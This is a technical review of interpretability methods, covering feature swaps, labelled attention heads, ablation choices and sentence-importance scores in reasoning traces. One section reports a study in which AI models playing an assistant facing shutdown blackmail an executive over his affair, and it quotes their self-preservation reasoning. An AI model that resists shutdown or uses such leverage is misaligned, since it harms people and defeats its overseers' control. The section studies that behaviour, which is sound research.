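The headline figure of 72.8% counts a pair as a success if any combination of fields worked at any strength. Most of the rise from 31.4% comes from choosing the best combination for each pair after seeing the results, which alone raises the figure to 69.8%. The controls had fewer chances to succeed, because the labelled features had seven combinations to try, while the random features had three sets and the top-k features had one. All of them got the strength search.

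The extra chances can't explain the gap to the random sets. Even if each random set had a 4.6% chance of a hit, seven independent tries would produce at least one hit only about 28% of the time. Birardi and Paulo report that 4.6% rate for a single random set at the default strength, but they report only 0.7% for the best of three random sets. These figures are inconsistent, because the best of three can't do worse than one of them does on average.

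The gap to the top-k sets is harder to interpret. In a separate test with Dallas as the target, an early version gave the top-k features the same search over fields. Sets of 21, 100 and 200 features then redirected 63%, 69% and 82% of the other states to Austin. Without the search, the same sets redirected 6%, 12% and 2%. Birardi and Paulo reasonably discarded the early version because it used their own labels to sort the top-k features into fields. The comparison still suggests that the labels help mainly by showing which influential features to leave out, and less by finding them. About 90% of the top 21 belonged to one of the eight labelled groups. A control that divided the top-k features into three random fields and searched the same seven combinations would separate the effect of the labels from that of the extra tries.

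The smaller domains give weaker evidence. For painters, the comparison with top-k sets covers only 56 pairs and shows no significant difference. For founders, the same comparison lists 50.0% for the labelled features instead of 41.7%, and its counts fit 90 pairs, so it probably left some pairs out. The US result has a p-value far below 10⁻³⁰, but the calculation treats 2,450 pairs as independent when they all come from 50 states. A few target states, such as Nevada and Maine, hardly ever worked with any source state.

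A swap can also count as a hit when the target isn't the first new token. When Birardi and Paulo swapped Minnesota for Florida, the first new token was "Beach", and "Tallahassee" reached a probability of about 30% three tokens later. With the best combination for each pair, 34.9% of the US pairs had a clean first token, meaning that the target's logit rose, the original's fell and the target overtook the original. The random sets did this in 15.3% of pairs, so the labelled features lead by a factor of about two on this measure, instead of a hundred. About four fifths of the clean cases were also hits, so some 28% of all pairs were both.

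At the default strength, the random sets removed the original answer in 74% to 88% of cases. In three of the four domains, they did so more often than the labelled features (88.1% against 64.4% for books). An experiment that recorded only the loss of the original answer would have rated random features above labelled ones in those domains. Making the model give a particular different answer is a stricter test, because few disturbances do that, whereas almost any large one can remove the original answer.

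Whether a swap works also depends on its strength, so testing with a single default multiplier can mislead. Most of the hits the search recovered came at multipliers near 2.4 or 6.9. Raising the multiplier to 50, 100 or 200 on 80 near misses produced no new hits. Swaps to Oklahoma often failed at 20, where the model began with a stray piece of computer code, and 37 of 42 such failures became hits at 5. A fixed multiplier of 20 would have made the Oklahoma labels look wrong when the multiplier was actually too high.

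Some failures pointed to wrong labels. Amplifying the features for Kansas produced "Hutchinson", a city in Kansas, instead of Topeka. Swapping Windows for Oculus produced "Rift", the name of the product, instead of "Palmer", the founder's first name. Birardi and Paulo suggest that the first group of features represents Kansas cities and that the second represents a product's identity more than its company. They offered these explanations after seeing the results, but a test of when the features fire could easily have missed both problems.

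Only the Dallas graph has a public human annotation, so the comparison with human labels used Dallas as the target and the other 49 states as sources. The automatic groups redirected 40 of the 49 to Austin and the human groups 38, a negligible difference. Runs with the human groups amplified far fewer features, an average of 4 against about 97, and used a typical multiplier of 2.0 against 4.1. Most of the features in the automatic groups may therefore add little. The test compares only the amplified features, because both versions used the automatic groups to suppress the source state.

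### Roles and routes

None of these swaps tests the role labels separately from the concept names. The capital field contains both features that detect "Austin" and features that promote it, and each swap suppresses or amplifies them together. If the pipeline had labelled every "say Austin" feature just "Austin", the experiment would have selected the same features and given the same hit rate. Birardi and Paulo also shuffled the labels among the human-chosen features, and the hits fell from 38 to 0. This shows that the assignment of labels matters, but the shuffle changed names and roles at the same time.

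A test of the role labels would compare features that share a concept but differ in role. One run would amplify features that detect "Texas", and another would amplify the same number of "say Texas" features in the same layers and at the same strength. If the labels are right, the "say Texas" features should push the model to write "Texas", while the features that detect "Texas" should push it towards "Austin" when the prompt asks for a capital.

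Even a successful swap doesn't show that the model normally takes the route we manipulated. Suppose "Austin" gets 1 point of its logit from the Texas features and 4 points from a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. If we remove the Texas features and amplify the California features tenfold, "Sacramento" gets 10 points and beats the 4 points left for "Austin", even though only a fifth of the original logit for "Austin" came through Texas. We learn even less about the route by amplifying "say Sacramento" features, since they can promote the word whatever else the model was computing.

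Swapping only the state features is more informative. The capital features are left unchanged, so the model has to find the new state's capital itself. It did so in 24.1% of pairs, which is good evidence that it can take the second step. Swapping only the city features worked in 8.3% of pairs, and adding them to a swap of the state and capital features lowered the success rate from 43.6% to 31.5%. For books, adding the character features lowered it from 66.7% to 5.6%. The computation normally starts from the city, so swapping the city features clearly doesn't just repeat the usual computation with a different city.

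Gentler interventions on the original prompt better test how the model normally reaches its answer. We could set the Texas features to zero, without amplifying anything, and measure how much the probability of "Austin" drops and whether the "say Austin" features weaken. Then we could repeat the ablation while holding the "say Austin" features at their original values. If most of the drop disappears, the Texas features were acting mainly through the "say Austin" features.

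### Attention heads with cognitive labels

In *Cognitive Mirrors*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for attention heads that perform eight functions: retrieval from the prompt, knowledge recall, semantic understanding, syntactic understanding, mathematical calculation, inference, logical reasoning and decision-making. They had GPT-4o break 570 benchmark questions into 3,402 subquestions, each with one function, and three annotators checked the results. In a question about a newspaper subscription with a 45% discount, "What is the normal cost?" counts as retrieval and "How much is the discount in dollars?" as calculation.

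They ran six models from the Llama, Qwen and Yi families on the subquestions and recorded each head's output, averaged over up to five important tokens of the answer. They then trained a small neural network as a probe to predict the function from these outputs. They scored each head for each function by gradient times input, taking the gradient of the probe's logit for that function.

The scores describe which heads the probe relies on. The answer to a calculation question is often a number such as "36", so a head whose output differs for digits could easily help the probe recognise "mathematical calculation" even if that head does no calculation. The probes were about 75% to 85% accurate.

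For each function, Ma and colleagues masked the attention heads that scored above the bend in the curve of sorted scores, multiplying their output by 0.001. This meant masking between 59 and 142 of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B. They compared the effect with masking an equal number of random heads. Their accuracy measure is the share of answers that stayed close to the model's own unmasked answer in wording or meaning, so 100% means that masking changed almost nothing, whether or not the answers were right.

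Many of the differences are large. In Llama 3.1 8B, masking the retrieval heads left 8.24% of retrieval answers intact, against 84.71% for random heads. For logical reasoning, the figures were 4.69% and 54.69%. Masking had less effect on mathematics, where the figures were 66.17% and 83.08%. But the pattern doesn't always hold. In Llama 3.2 3B, masking the mathematics heads left 80.10% of the answers intact, while masking random heads left only 69.65%, the opposite of what we would expect from the label. In Yi-1.5-6B, the two conditions tied for mathematics, and masking random heads damaged recall slightly more.

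In Qwen3-8B, masking the logic heads also did no more damage than masking random heads, leaving 21.88% of the answers intact against 20.31%. Masking random heads already changed about four answers out of five, which left little room for a specialised set to do more damage, so the result is almost no evidence for or against the label. Masking fewer heads would have made the test more sensitive.

The random heads match the labelled ones only in number. Ma and colleagues report that retrieval heads cluster in the middle layers and mathematics heads appear more often in higher ones, whereas the random heads come from the whole network. Some of the difference could therefore be due to the heads' layers rather than their function. Drawing the control heads from the same layers would have ruled this out without extra computation.

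The choice of answer tokens can also change the result. Masking 50 retrieval heads in Llama 3.1 8B left 89% of answers intact when the probe had selected the heads using the first answer token, 48% when it had used the five important tokens, and 12% when it had used all the answer tokens. The first set of heads seems dispensable and the third essential, even though all three sets are labeled "retrieval heads".

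For a test of specificity, Ma and colleagues masked retrieval heads during recall questions and recall heads during retrieval questions. They measured the results by accuracy and by COMET, a score from machine translation research that gives each answer a grade for similarity instead of a pass or fail. Lower values mean more damage:

| Model | Masked heads | Retrieval, accuracy | Retrieval, COMET | Recall, accuracy | Recall, COMET |
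|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Random | 84.71 | 90.83 | 83.84 | 87.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Retrieval | 8.24 | 44.96 | 33.33 | 72.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Recall | 75.29 | 86.79 | 38.38 | 56.93 |
| Qwen3-8B | Random | 75.29 | 92.81 | 53.54 | 89.90 |
| Qwen3-8B | Retrieval | 38.24 | 59.19 | 57.58 | 79.26 |
| Qwen3-8B | Recall | 71.18 | 83.31 | 30.30 | 64.81 |

In Qwen3-8B, masking either set of heads lowers accuracy on its own function and leaves accuracy on the other close to the random level, as expected if both sets are specific. In Llama 3.1 8B, the recall heads are fairly specific, since masking them hardly affects retrieval, but the retrieval heads are not. Masking the retrieval heads leaves recall accuracy at 33.33%, lower than the 38.38% that remains after masking the recall heads themselves. This conflicts with Ma and colleagues' conclusion that the matching heads always cause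 the larger drop.

COMET puts the two sets in the expected order, 56.93 against 72.05. The two measures can disagree if masking the retrieval heads changes many answers just enough to fail the accuracy threshold, while masking the recall heads changes fewer answers but more drastically. The accuracy percentages are also consistent with a test set of 99 recall questions. If so, the difference between 33.33% and 38.38% is five answers and could be chance. But masking either set reduced recall accuracy by about half or more, so Llama's "retrieval" heads clearly also do something that answering recall questions requires. They may help the model read the question, which is necessary for every subquestion.

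When Ma and colleagues masked retrieval heads throughout a chain of subquestions, accuracy on the later inference, logic and decision steps fell to zero. They interpret this as evidence of a hierarchy in which basic functions support higher ones. But accuracy would also fall to zero if the model could no longer read its prompt, and the experiment did not mask random heads for comparison.

They also tested how the heads affect accuracy on ordinary problems. On 100 school mathematics problems, masking the mathematics heads reduced Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy from 64% to 34%, even though masking random heads had done more damage on the subquestions. Without a random control on the same problems, we can't tell how much of this drop is specific to mathematics. Strengthening the mathematics heads raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 82% to 84%, but so did strengthening the semantic heads. Each percentage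 point is one problem, so these gains are too small to support either label.

### Vision and language

In *Investigating the Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) extended the method to models that answer questions about images. Their dataset has 5,744 subquestions and covers eight functions, such as recognising colours and shapes, recognising objects, and recalling facts from text. They trained a separate probe on each head and used the probe's accuracy as the head's score. They then masked the top 10% of heads for each function and averaged the results over five runs. A language model judged whether the answers were right, which fixes the main weakness of the earlier accuracy measure.

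In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, masking the mathematics heads reduced correct answers to mathematics subquestions to 0%, compared with 65.85% when random heads were masked. In the larger Qwen2.5-VL-7B, masking the mathematics heads left 72.55% of answers close to the originals, about the same as the 72.94% for random heads. Heads found by the same method can therefore be decisive in one model but matter about as much as random heads in a closely related one.

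The results on complete questions vary just as much. They are percentages of right answers before and after masking, with 200 questions per benchmark. For the first benchmark, which tests general knowledge about an image, Jiang and colleagues masked the object-recognition heads. For the second, which tests simple arithmetic on pictured shapes, they masked the mathematics heads.

| Model | Knowledge questions | Arithmetic questions |
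|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 54 → 7 | 94 → 0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55 → 55 | 70 → 59 |
| InternVL3-2B | 46 → 44 | 20 → 29 |
| InternVL3-8B | 51 → 53 | 93 → 13 |
| Gemma 3n, smaller | 21 → 18 | 14 → 14 |
| Gemma 3n, larger | 20 → 21 | 14 → 13 |

Masking the object-recognition heads caused large drops for Qwen2.5-VL-3B on both benchmarks and InternVL3-8B on arithmetic, and a moderate drop for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on arithmetic. Other scores changed little or improved, though Jiang and colleagues describe the result as a significant drop across all models. The two Gemma models and InternVL3-2B were already so weak at arithmetic that masking couldn't lower their scores much. But Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B scored high enough on the knowledge questions for a large drop to be possible, and their scores didn't fall. In those models, the object-recognition heads either aren't necessary for such questions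 or have substitutes.

Overlap between categories is another obstacle to specificity. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 18% of the heads with a functional label had more than one. If 20 heads serve both mathematics and inference, masking the mathematics heads will damage inference even if both labels are right. Masking the shared and unshared heads in separate runs would show which cause the damage.

### Effects that change with the prompt

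Both head studies treat a function as something that stays the same across questions with different answers. A feature or head that serves such a function needs a different measure from one that represents fixed information. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, distinguish "value-like" features, tied to stable information such as a city's country, from "pointer-like" features, which serve an operation on whatever the prompt contains. A feature that helps the model copy the word after a repeated phrase would be pointer-like, because the word changes from prompt to prompt.

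The experiments used three types of SAE at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, each with about 65,000 features. To find pointer-like features, they used tasks in which the model copies from a list of random words, matches trigger words to labels, or applies a rule about invented words such as "storpist". A translation task combines such an operation with vocabulary the model already knows. Each task has 1,000 families of prompts with 50 questions per family, and the model answers all of them correctly. A feature that recurs across so many different answers is unlikely to represent any one of them. To find value-like features, the experiments used an existing test for features that change a city's country without changing its other attributes.

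The search for pointer-like features returned very small sets, such as 4 or 5 features for copying and 20 to 78 for the invented rules, depending on the SAE. A few recurred in several tasks. The value-like sets contained 2,828 to 12,900 features and did not overlap with the pointer-like sets.

Replacing a model's activations with an SAE's reconstruction changes the output even before anyone removes a feature, which introduces an error into many SAE experiments. To avoid this error, Hoang and colleagues run the rest of the model twice, once from the full reconstruction and once from the reconstruction without the feature, and subtract the first set of logits from the second. They repeat this on many prompts to get a set of logit changes for each feature.

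These changes rarely pointed in one consistent direction. They were mostly scattered for pointer-like features and more often organised for value-like features, though usually along several directions. A feature can therefore have a clear description and affect the answers without giving researchers a reliable direction for steering.

In a category test, the output we measure should change with the prompt. Suppose a copying feature adds 1 to the logit of the right word, and the right word differs on each of ten prompts. Removing the feature lowers the logit of each prompt's right word by 1, but averaged over all ten prompts, it lowers the logit of any one of these words by only 0.1. A fixed measure such as "the logit of Austin" would therefore badly underrate a category like "copying", and a ranking of categories based on it would favour those that promote the same words on every prompt.

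Some of the contrast between the two kinds of feature may come from how the researchers selected them. They chose the value-like features by intervening on one attribute, which favours features with organised effects, but they began their search for pointer-like features with activity just before the answer. All the results come from one layer of one model.

### The kind of ablation

"Removing" a category can mean several things, and the result may depend on which one we choose. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices behind every such experiment on circuits: the size of the units, whether to change a whole unit or only one of its connections, the replacement value, the token positions, whether to remove information or restore it, and whether to change the circuit or everything outside it. Seven earlier studies each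 used a different combination. A circuit's measured quality was highly sensitive to these choices, so Miller and colleagues conclude that its score reflects the researchers' method as well as the circuit.

The easiest choice to overlook in an ablation is the value that replaces a component's output. Suppose a head outputs 6 on prompts about the capital of Texas and 4 on prompts about the capital of California, where 5 units mean "name a capital" and the remaining 1 or −1 indicates the state. Setting the output to zero removes both kinds of information, while setting it to 5, the mean over prompts about capitals, removes only the state. The mean over ordinary text might be 0.2, and using that would be nearly the same as zero ablation. The term "mean ablation" therefore doesn't define the intervention until we know which texts were averaged. Another common method, adding random noise to the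 input embeddings, can push the model into states that it never reaches on real text, and so can zero ablation.

Jiang and colleagues provide a more recent example. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, they compared masking with two kinds of replacement, in which a head gets its output from a random question about a different function or the mean over such questions. These are the percentages of right answers that remained:

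| Heads | Masked | Random replacement | Mean replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of facts from text | 57.14 | 12.86 | 10.00 |
| Reading and extracting text | 62.96 | 35.79 | 35.19 |
| Mathematics | 2.43 | 17.07 | 37.17 |

Masking makes the mathematics heads look indispensable and the recall heads much less so, but mean replacement causes more damage when applied to the recall heads. Jiang and colleagues correctly emphasise that all three methods cause substantial damage, but ranking the functions by importance gives opposite orders under masking and mean replacement. This may be because replacement removes information and also inserts output from a different task, which may interfere with recall more than with mathematics. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* treats replacement values as different doses of one intervention. That could explain the reversal only if masking is the stronger dose for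 the mathematics heads and the weaker one for the recall heads.

Removing a category tests whether the output depends on it, and removing everything else tests whether the category alone is enough to produce the output. As with single units, the two tests give different results when categories can replace each other or only work together, so a study should report both.

### When other components make up for the loss

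An ablation can also understate a category's contribution because the rest of the model responds to the change. The simplest such response comes from normalisation and needs no backup component. Before a language model computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by its overall size. Suppose Texas features and a shortcut each add 3 units to the stream in the "Austin" direction, and the stream also contains 4 units in a perpendicular direction. Its length is √(6² + 4²) = 7.2, so the "Austin" part after normalisation is 6 / 7.2 = 0.83. Without the Texas features, the length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, and the "Austin" part is 3 / 5 = 0.60. Removing the Texas features, which supplied half of the "Austin" part, therefore lowers its normalised value by only 28%.

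Later components can also change what they do, as the backup name-mover heads in GPT-2 Small do when the main ones are missing. Backups may be in the same category as the components they replace, as in that case, or in a different one. If they are in a different one, the effect of removing the whole category at once will still understate its contribution.

Repeating the ablation with all later components frozen at their original values can reveal compensation. If the logit difference falls by 1.0 when they are frozen and by 0.4 when they are free, the later components compensated for 0.6. This works well for units that act directly on the output, such as "say Austin" features, but poorly for Texas features. Their effect runs mostly through later features, so freezing those blocks the normal effect along with any compensation.

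For a category in the middle of the network, we can instead look for later units whose contribution to the answer rises after the ablation, and measure what the category adds when they are absent:

conditional effect of C = F(without B) − F(without B and C)

Here B is the set of suspected backups. If F = min(1, x1 + x2), with Texas as x1 and a shortcut as x2, removing Texas alone has no effect, but its conditional effect, measured with the shortcut already removed, is 1. The researcher should choose B on one set of prompts and measure the effect on another, since some units will seem to rise by chance. The experiment also needs a control that removes random units from the same layers instead of B, because removing many components may make the model more fragile in general.

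Compensation can distort a ranking of categories as well as a single result. Removing a category in an early layer leaves more later components that could compensate than removing one just before the output. The same ablation could therefore understate the importance of "Dallas" more than that of "say Austin".

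## Which kinds of sentence matter in a reasoning trace

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought, called a trace, before they answer. If we delete a sentence from the trace, the model may write it again, much as models can make up for a missing attention head. Sentences are still an attractive unit for category scores because anyone can read them and we can replace one without access to the model's activations.

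*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) uses functional categories to find out which kinds of reasoning step steer a model towards its answer. The researchers mainly studied DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on mathematics. They tested it ten times on each of 1,000 problems, chose ten that it solved 25% to 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences. The results therefore describe problems that the model solves only some of the time. If it always solved a problem, hardly any sentence would seem to matter.

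### Eight functions

Bogdan and colleagues sort sentences by what they do in the argument:

| Function | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Problem setup | Reading or rephrasing the problem | "I need to find the area of a circle with radius 5 cm." |
| Plan generation | Choosing what to do next | "I'll solve this by applying the area formula." |
| Fact retrieval | Recalling facts or formulas | "The formula for the area of a circle is A = πr²." |
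| Active computation | Calculating or rearranging | "Substituting r = 5: A = π × 5² = 25π." |
| Uncertainty management | Expressing doubt, backtracking | "Wait, I made a mistake earlier." |
| Result consolidation | Combining or summarising results | "So the area is 25π square cm" |
| Self-checking | Verifying earlier steps | "Let me verify" |
| Final answer emission | Stating the answer | "Therefore, the answer is" |

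GPT-4o was given the problem and the whole trace, divided into numbered sentences. It labeled each sentence with one or more functions and listed the earlier sentences it depended on. Active computation made up 32.7% of the sentences, fact retrieval 20.1%, planning 15.5% and uncertainty management 14.0%. Only 0.7% stated the final answer.

Some of the categories are hard to tell apart. The instructions to GPT-4o put "proposing alternative plans" under uncertainty management, yet it labelled a sentence beginning "Alternatively, maybe I can calculate" as planning, and that sentence was the most important one in its trace. GPT-4o also labelled "Let me check that" as uncertainty management but "Wait, let me check my calculations again" as self-checking. A few such label errors could move the most influential sentences into another category.

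Showing the labeller the whole trace may also inflate the score for planning. A vague remark looks more like a plan if the next ten sentences carry it out, and a remark that the model followed up is more likely to have influenced the answer. Labelling each sentence without seeing the text after it would remove this bias.

### From rollouts to an importance score

An older way to score a sentence is to interrupt the model just before and just after the sentence, make it answer each time, and compare the answers. Bogdan and colleagues did this 100 times at each sentence. This method undervalues planning, because even a good plan doesn't help a model that has to answer before carrying it out.

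Their main method lets the model finish. For each sentence S, they generated 100 continuations, or rollouts, with S in place and another 100 from the point just before S, where the model writes some other sentence T instead. An embedding model, which turns sentences into lists of numbers, then measures how similar S and T are in meaning. The score uses only the rollouts in which T differs from S, meaning that their cosine similarity is below the median of about 0.8:

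importance(S) = Σ p′(a) × ln(p′(a) / p(a)), over all answers a

Here p(a) is the share of rollouts that reach answer a with S in place, and p′(a) is the share when a different sentence replaces S. This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when the two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge.

One of the problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first multiplies five digits by four bits to get 20, which is wrong because the leading 6 needs only three bits. The fourteenth sentence then proposes converting the number to decimal, which leads to the right answer, 19. Suppose the rollouts for that sentence came out like this (the counts are invented):

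| Rollouts | Number | Answer 19 | Answer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence kept | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Replaced by a similar sentence | 60 | 48 | 12 |
| Replaced by a different sentence | 40 | 12 | 28 |

With the sentence, 80% of the answers are right, compared with 30% when a different sentence replaces it. The importance is 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.2) = 0.58. If we used all 100 replacements, including the similar ones, 60% of the answers would be right and the score would be only 0.10. Bogdan and colleagues write that the unfiltered score may overestimate the importance of sentences that the model tends to rewrite in much the same way. The example suggests that it underestimates them, because similar replacements lead to similar answers and make the two distributions more alike.

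The score measures the size of a sentence's effect but not its direction, so a sentence that makes a correct solution wrong can score as high as one that corrects a wrong solution. Noise also raises the score, as it raises a sum of absolute scores. With two equally likely answers and only 10 rollouts left after filtering, a sentence with no effect would score about 0.055 on average, compared with 0.013 for 60 rollouts. Computation sentences have fewer different replacements than planning sentences, so noise should inflate their scores more and is unlikely to be the reason if planning still ranks above computation.

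A variant of the method measures the effect of a sentence S on later sentences. It takes the probability that a given later sentence, or one like it, appears when S is in place, and subtracts the probability that it appears when a different sentence replaces S. In a problem about page numbers, "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" raised the probability of one later check by 0.32.

### Measuring attention to a sentence

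Two further measures use the model's internals. The first is based on the attention each sentence receives from sentences at least four places later. Some attention heads spread this attention evenly, while others concentrate it on a few sentences. Bogdan and colleagues call the second kind receiver heads and identify them by kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values are far above the rest. They score each sentence by its average attention from the 16 heads with the highest kurtosis.

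Attention alone doesn't show that a sentence has an effect, so they also removed receiver heads and compared the result with removing the same number of other heads from the same layers. With all heads intact, the model's accuracy on 32 problems was 64.1%. Removing 512 of its 1,920 heads lowered accuracy to 27.7% when they were receiver heads and 37.3% when they were controls. The difference is statistically significant, but showing it required removing over a quarter of the heads.

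The second measure blocks all attention to one sentence, in every head and layer, and records how much the model's predictions for each later token change. This estimates the direct effect of one sentence on another, whereas resampling gives the total effect, including whatever passes through the sentences in between. Like zero ablation, blocking attention puts the model in conditions that never occur in normal use.

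### Planning first, or computation first

The ranking of sentence categories depends on the measure. Active computation scores highest when the model has to answer immediately. With resampling, planning and uncertainty management score higher than computation and fact retrieval, while self-checking scores low and final answers score lowest. Receiver-head scores are also high for planning and uncertainty management, but they are similarly high for self-checking. Self-checking sentences therefore attract a lot of attention from later text but, on average, do little to change the answer.

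The resampling result is a mean per sentence. Computation sentences are about twice as common as planning sentences, so planning would have the larger total only if its mean were more than 2.1 times that of computation.

Sentences in the same category can also vary widely in importance, which the mean doesn't show. In the trace about binary digits, GPT-4o labelled eight of the first 74 sentences as planning. One proposes the decimal conversion, one sets up the mistaken shortcut, and another just says "Let me compute each term". If one of the eight scored 0.58 and the other seven 0.02 each, the mean would be 0.09, although a typical planning sentence hardly mattered. Bogdan and colleagues' chart of attention by category shows how much the traces vary, but it averages over the sentences within each trace. To support a claim about planning in general, it would help to also report the median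 and the share of sentences above some threshold.

Another problem with reading the scores as effects of a function is that the model usually replaces an uncertainty-management sentence with another of the same kind. The score then compares two expressions of doubt, so a high value means that the content of the doubt matters. To test whether doubt itself matters, we would need to compare rollouts that contain a doubting sentence with rollouts where a sentence from another category replaces it.

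The pattern held in a second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on the same ten problems. For the attention measure, Bogdan and colleagues used this model's top 64 heads instead of 16 because the differences between categories were more pronounced. The same categories ranked highest with either number, but the size of the differences is less reliable because they chose the cut-off after seeing the results.

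Sentence by sentence, the measures agree only weakly. These are the average rank correlations within a trace:

| Measures compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Receiver-head attention and resampling | 0.22 |
| Receiver-head attention and blocked attention | 0.19 |
| Blocked attention and resampling, all pairs of sentences | 0.20 |
| Blocked attention and resampling, pairs fewer than five sentences apart | 0.34 |

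Bogdan and colleagues consider the correlations with blocked attention substantial, given that the two measures capture different aspects of causality and resampling is noisy. In the comparisons with resampling, the correlation was positive in 18 or 19 of the 20 traces. But a correlation of 0.2 is too low to use one measure in place of another. All of these figures concern effects on later sentences, so they don't directly validate the ranking by effect on the final answer.

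Other work with the same function labels ranks them differently. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) scores each step by how much it changes the chance of reaching the correct answer, and reports how often steps of each kind are consequential. In a reasoning model's correct responses, active computation and uncertainty management were most often consequential. In incorrect responses from a model that was not using its thinking mode, final answers were most often consequential, which suggests that the model often made up a wrong answer at the very end. Final answers ranked last in *Thought Anchors*, whose analysis excluded sentences written after the model had settled on an answer.

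### When a removed sentence comes back

Suppose a resampled rollout leaves out the sentence about decimal conversion but states the same idea five sentences later. It counts as a rollout without the sentence, yet it contains the same plan and will probably reach the same answer. Resampling then underestimates how much the plan matters, and the error is largest for ideas the model keeps generating.

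In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) address this by removing the idea each time it reappears. They resample from the sentence's position and find the new sentence closest to it in meaning. If the match is close enough, they resample again from there, and continue until the idea no longer reappears or they reach a maximum number of attempts. An idea's resilience is the number of times it reappears. Their revised score, counterfactual++ importance, uses only rollouts in which no similar sentence appears later.

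In the invented example, suppose that 10 of the 40 rollouts with a different sentence return to the decimal conversion later, and 8 of those 10 get the right answer. Of the 30 that never return to it, only 4 (13%) get the right answer. Comparing that 13% with 80% gives a revised score of 1.03, up from 0.58.

This correction can overshoot when a category is nearly the same as the outcome. A model that is going to write a threatening email will usually mention the threat in its plan. If we keep only traces that never mention a threat, we have mostly selected traces that end without the email, whatever led the model to its decision. Resampling each time a threat reappears is better than discarding the traces that mention one, but it doesn't remove this overlap between category and outcome.

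### Self-preservation in a blackmail scenario

Macar and colleagues applied the method to a fictional workplace in which the model plays Alex, an AI assistant with access to company email. Alex learns that Kyle, the new chief technology officer, is having an affair and will wipe Alex at 5 pm. Some models respond by threatening to expose the affair. The researchers collected 20 traces that led to blackmail from each of four open reasoning models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B, and generated 100 rollouts per sentence.

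A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, sorted the sentences into categories made for this scenario, such as assessing the situation, identifying leverage, planning and self-preservation. The self-preservation sentences, such as "My primary goal is survival" and "Must prevent wipe at all costs", seem to express the obvious motive.

The ordinary resampling score was similar for all categories, so it did not contradict that reading. With the revised score, planning sentences stood out and self-preservation sentences fell to about 0.001 to 0.003. For example, a score of 0.003 corresponds to blackmail in 46% of rollouts instead of 50%. Self-preservation sentences also had the lowest resilience in all four models, disappearing after about one to four attempts to remove them.

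These values are surprisingly low, since with 100 rollouts on each side and two equally likely outcomes, chance alone would produce an average of about 0.01. Either most rollouts ended the same way with or without the sentence, or the calculation smooths the counts somehow. If nearly all the rollouts ended in blackmail, no sentence was likely to change the outcome much, although planning sentences did score higher in the same traces.

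The labelling rule makes the low score for self-preservation more convincing. GPT-4.1-mini had to use the self-preservation label for a plan that emphasised survival, which should have moved some influential sentences into that category. An insertion experiment also supports the result. Adding self-preservation sentences to the traces barely changed the rate of blackmail, whether the researchers took the sentences from elsewhere or had the model generate them in context.

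Inserting sentences that the model generated is more informative than inserting handwritten ones, because models often ignore text they would not have written. Handwritten expressions of doubt or ethical concern had little effect on blackmail, while similar sentences that the model generated at that point in the trace sometimes eliminated it. This advantage may not extend to every task. On mathematics problems, the model ignored 32.3% of the sentences it had generated in the reasoning that immediately followed them, compared with only 9.2% of the handwritten ones.

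Macar and colleagues suggest that self-preservation statements are rationalisations after the fact, but their experiment doesn't show this. Deleting "My primary goal is survival" from the trace leaves the email about the 5 pm wipe in the prompt, so a model that responds to that threat could behave the same way whether or not it writes the motive down. A better test of the motive would be to change the prompt so that Alex faces no shutdown, while keeping Kyle's affair and the business conflict. The researchers describe the result as a null finding from a black-box method and don't claim that it settles whether self-preservation plays a role.

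### Categories derived from activations

People devised the eight functions to describe mathematical reasoning. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) derived categories from the models instead. They averaged a model's activations over each sentence and trained a very small SAE, with 5 to 50 features, on about 430,000 sentences. At most three features can be active for any sentence. A language model then named each feature from 200 example sentences.

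The version selected for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the main model in *Thought Anchors*, has five categories: numeric computation, conditional reasoning, problem restatement, metacognitive markers and recall of domain knowledge. None of them is planning. "Let me compute each term" would probably count as a metacognitive marker, a group that includes "Hmm" and "Wait". The proposal to convert to decimal begins with "Alternatively, maybe", which is typical of conditional reasoning. Sentences from the planning category, which came first under resampling, would therefore be split among groups whose other members are quite different.

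The taxonomy for R1-Distill-Llama-8B is closer to the eight functions, with separate categories for planning, expressing uncertainty and self-checking. But its self-checking category includes sentences such as "maybe I made a mistake", which *Thought Anchors* would count as uncertainty management. Suppose uncertainty management has four backtracking sentences that score 0.20 each and six expressions of doubt that score 0.02 each, while self-checking has ten sentences that score 0.02 each. Uncertainty management has the higher mean score, 0.092 compared with 0.02. If the four backtracking sentences move to self-checking, that category has the higher mean, 0.071 compared with 0.02, even though each sentence's score is the same.

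The planning result might also hold for the Llama categories, but the order of uncertainty and self-checking could easily reverse. Testing this would take little work because the existing rollouts would only need new labels.

Categories from activations don't depend on a researcher's list, and they can be fairly stable. Venhoff and colleagues retrained a 15-feature SAE for another model, Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, with five random seeds and found matches for 93.3% of the features on average. A person also named the same model's 15 categories independently, and these names fully matched the machine-generated ones for eight categories and partly matched them for six. In the partial matches, the person's names often described the subject matter and the machine-generated names the function, which is the difference that matters most here.

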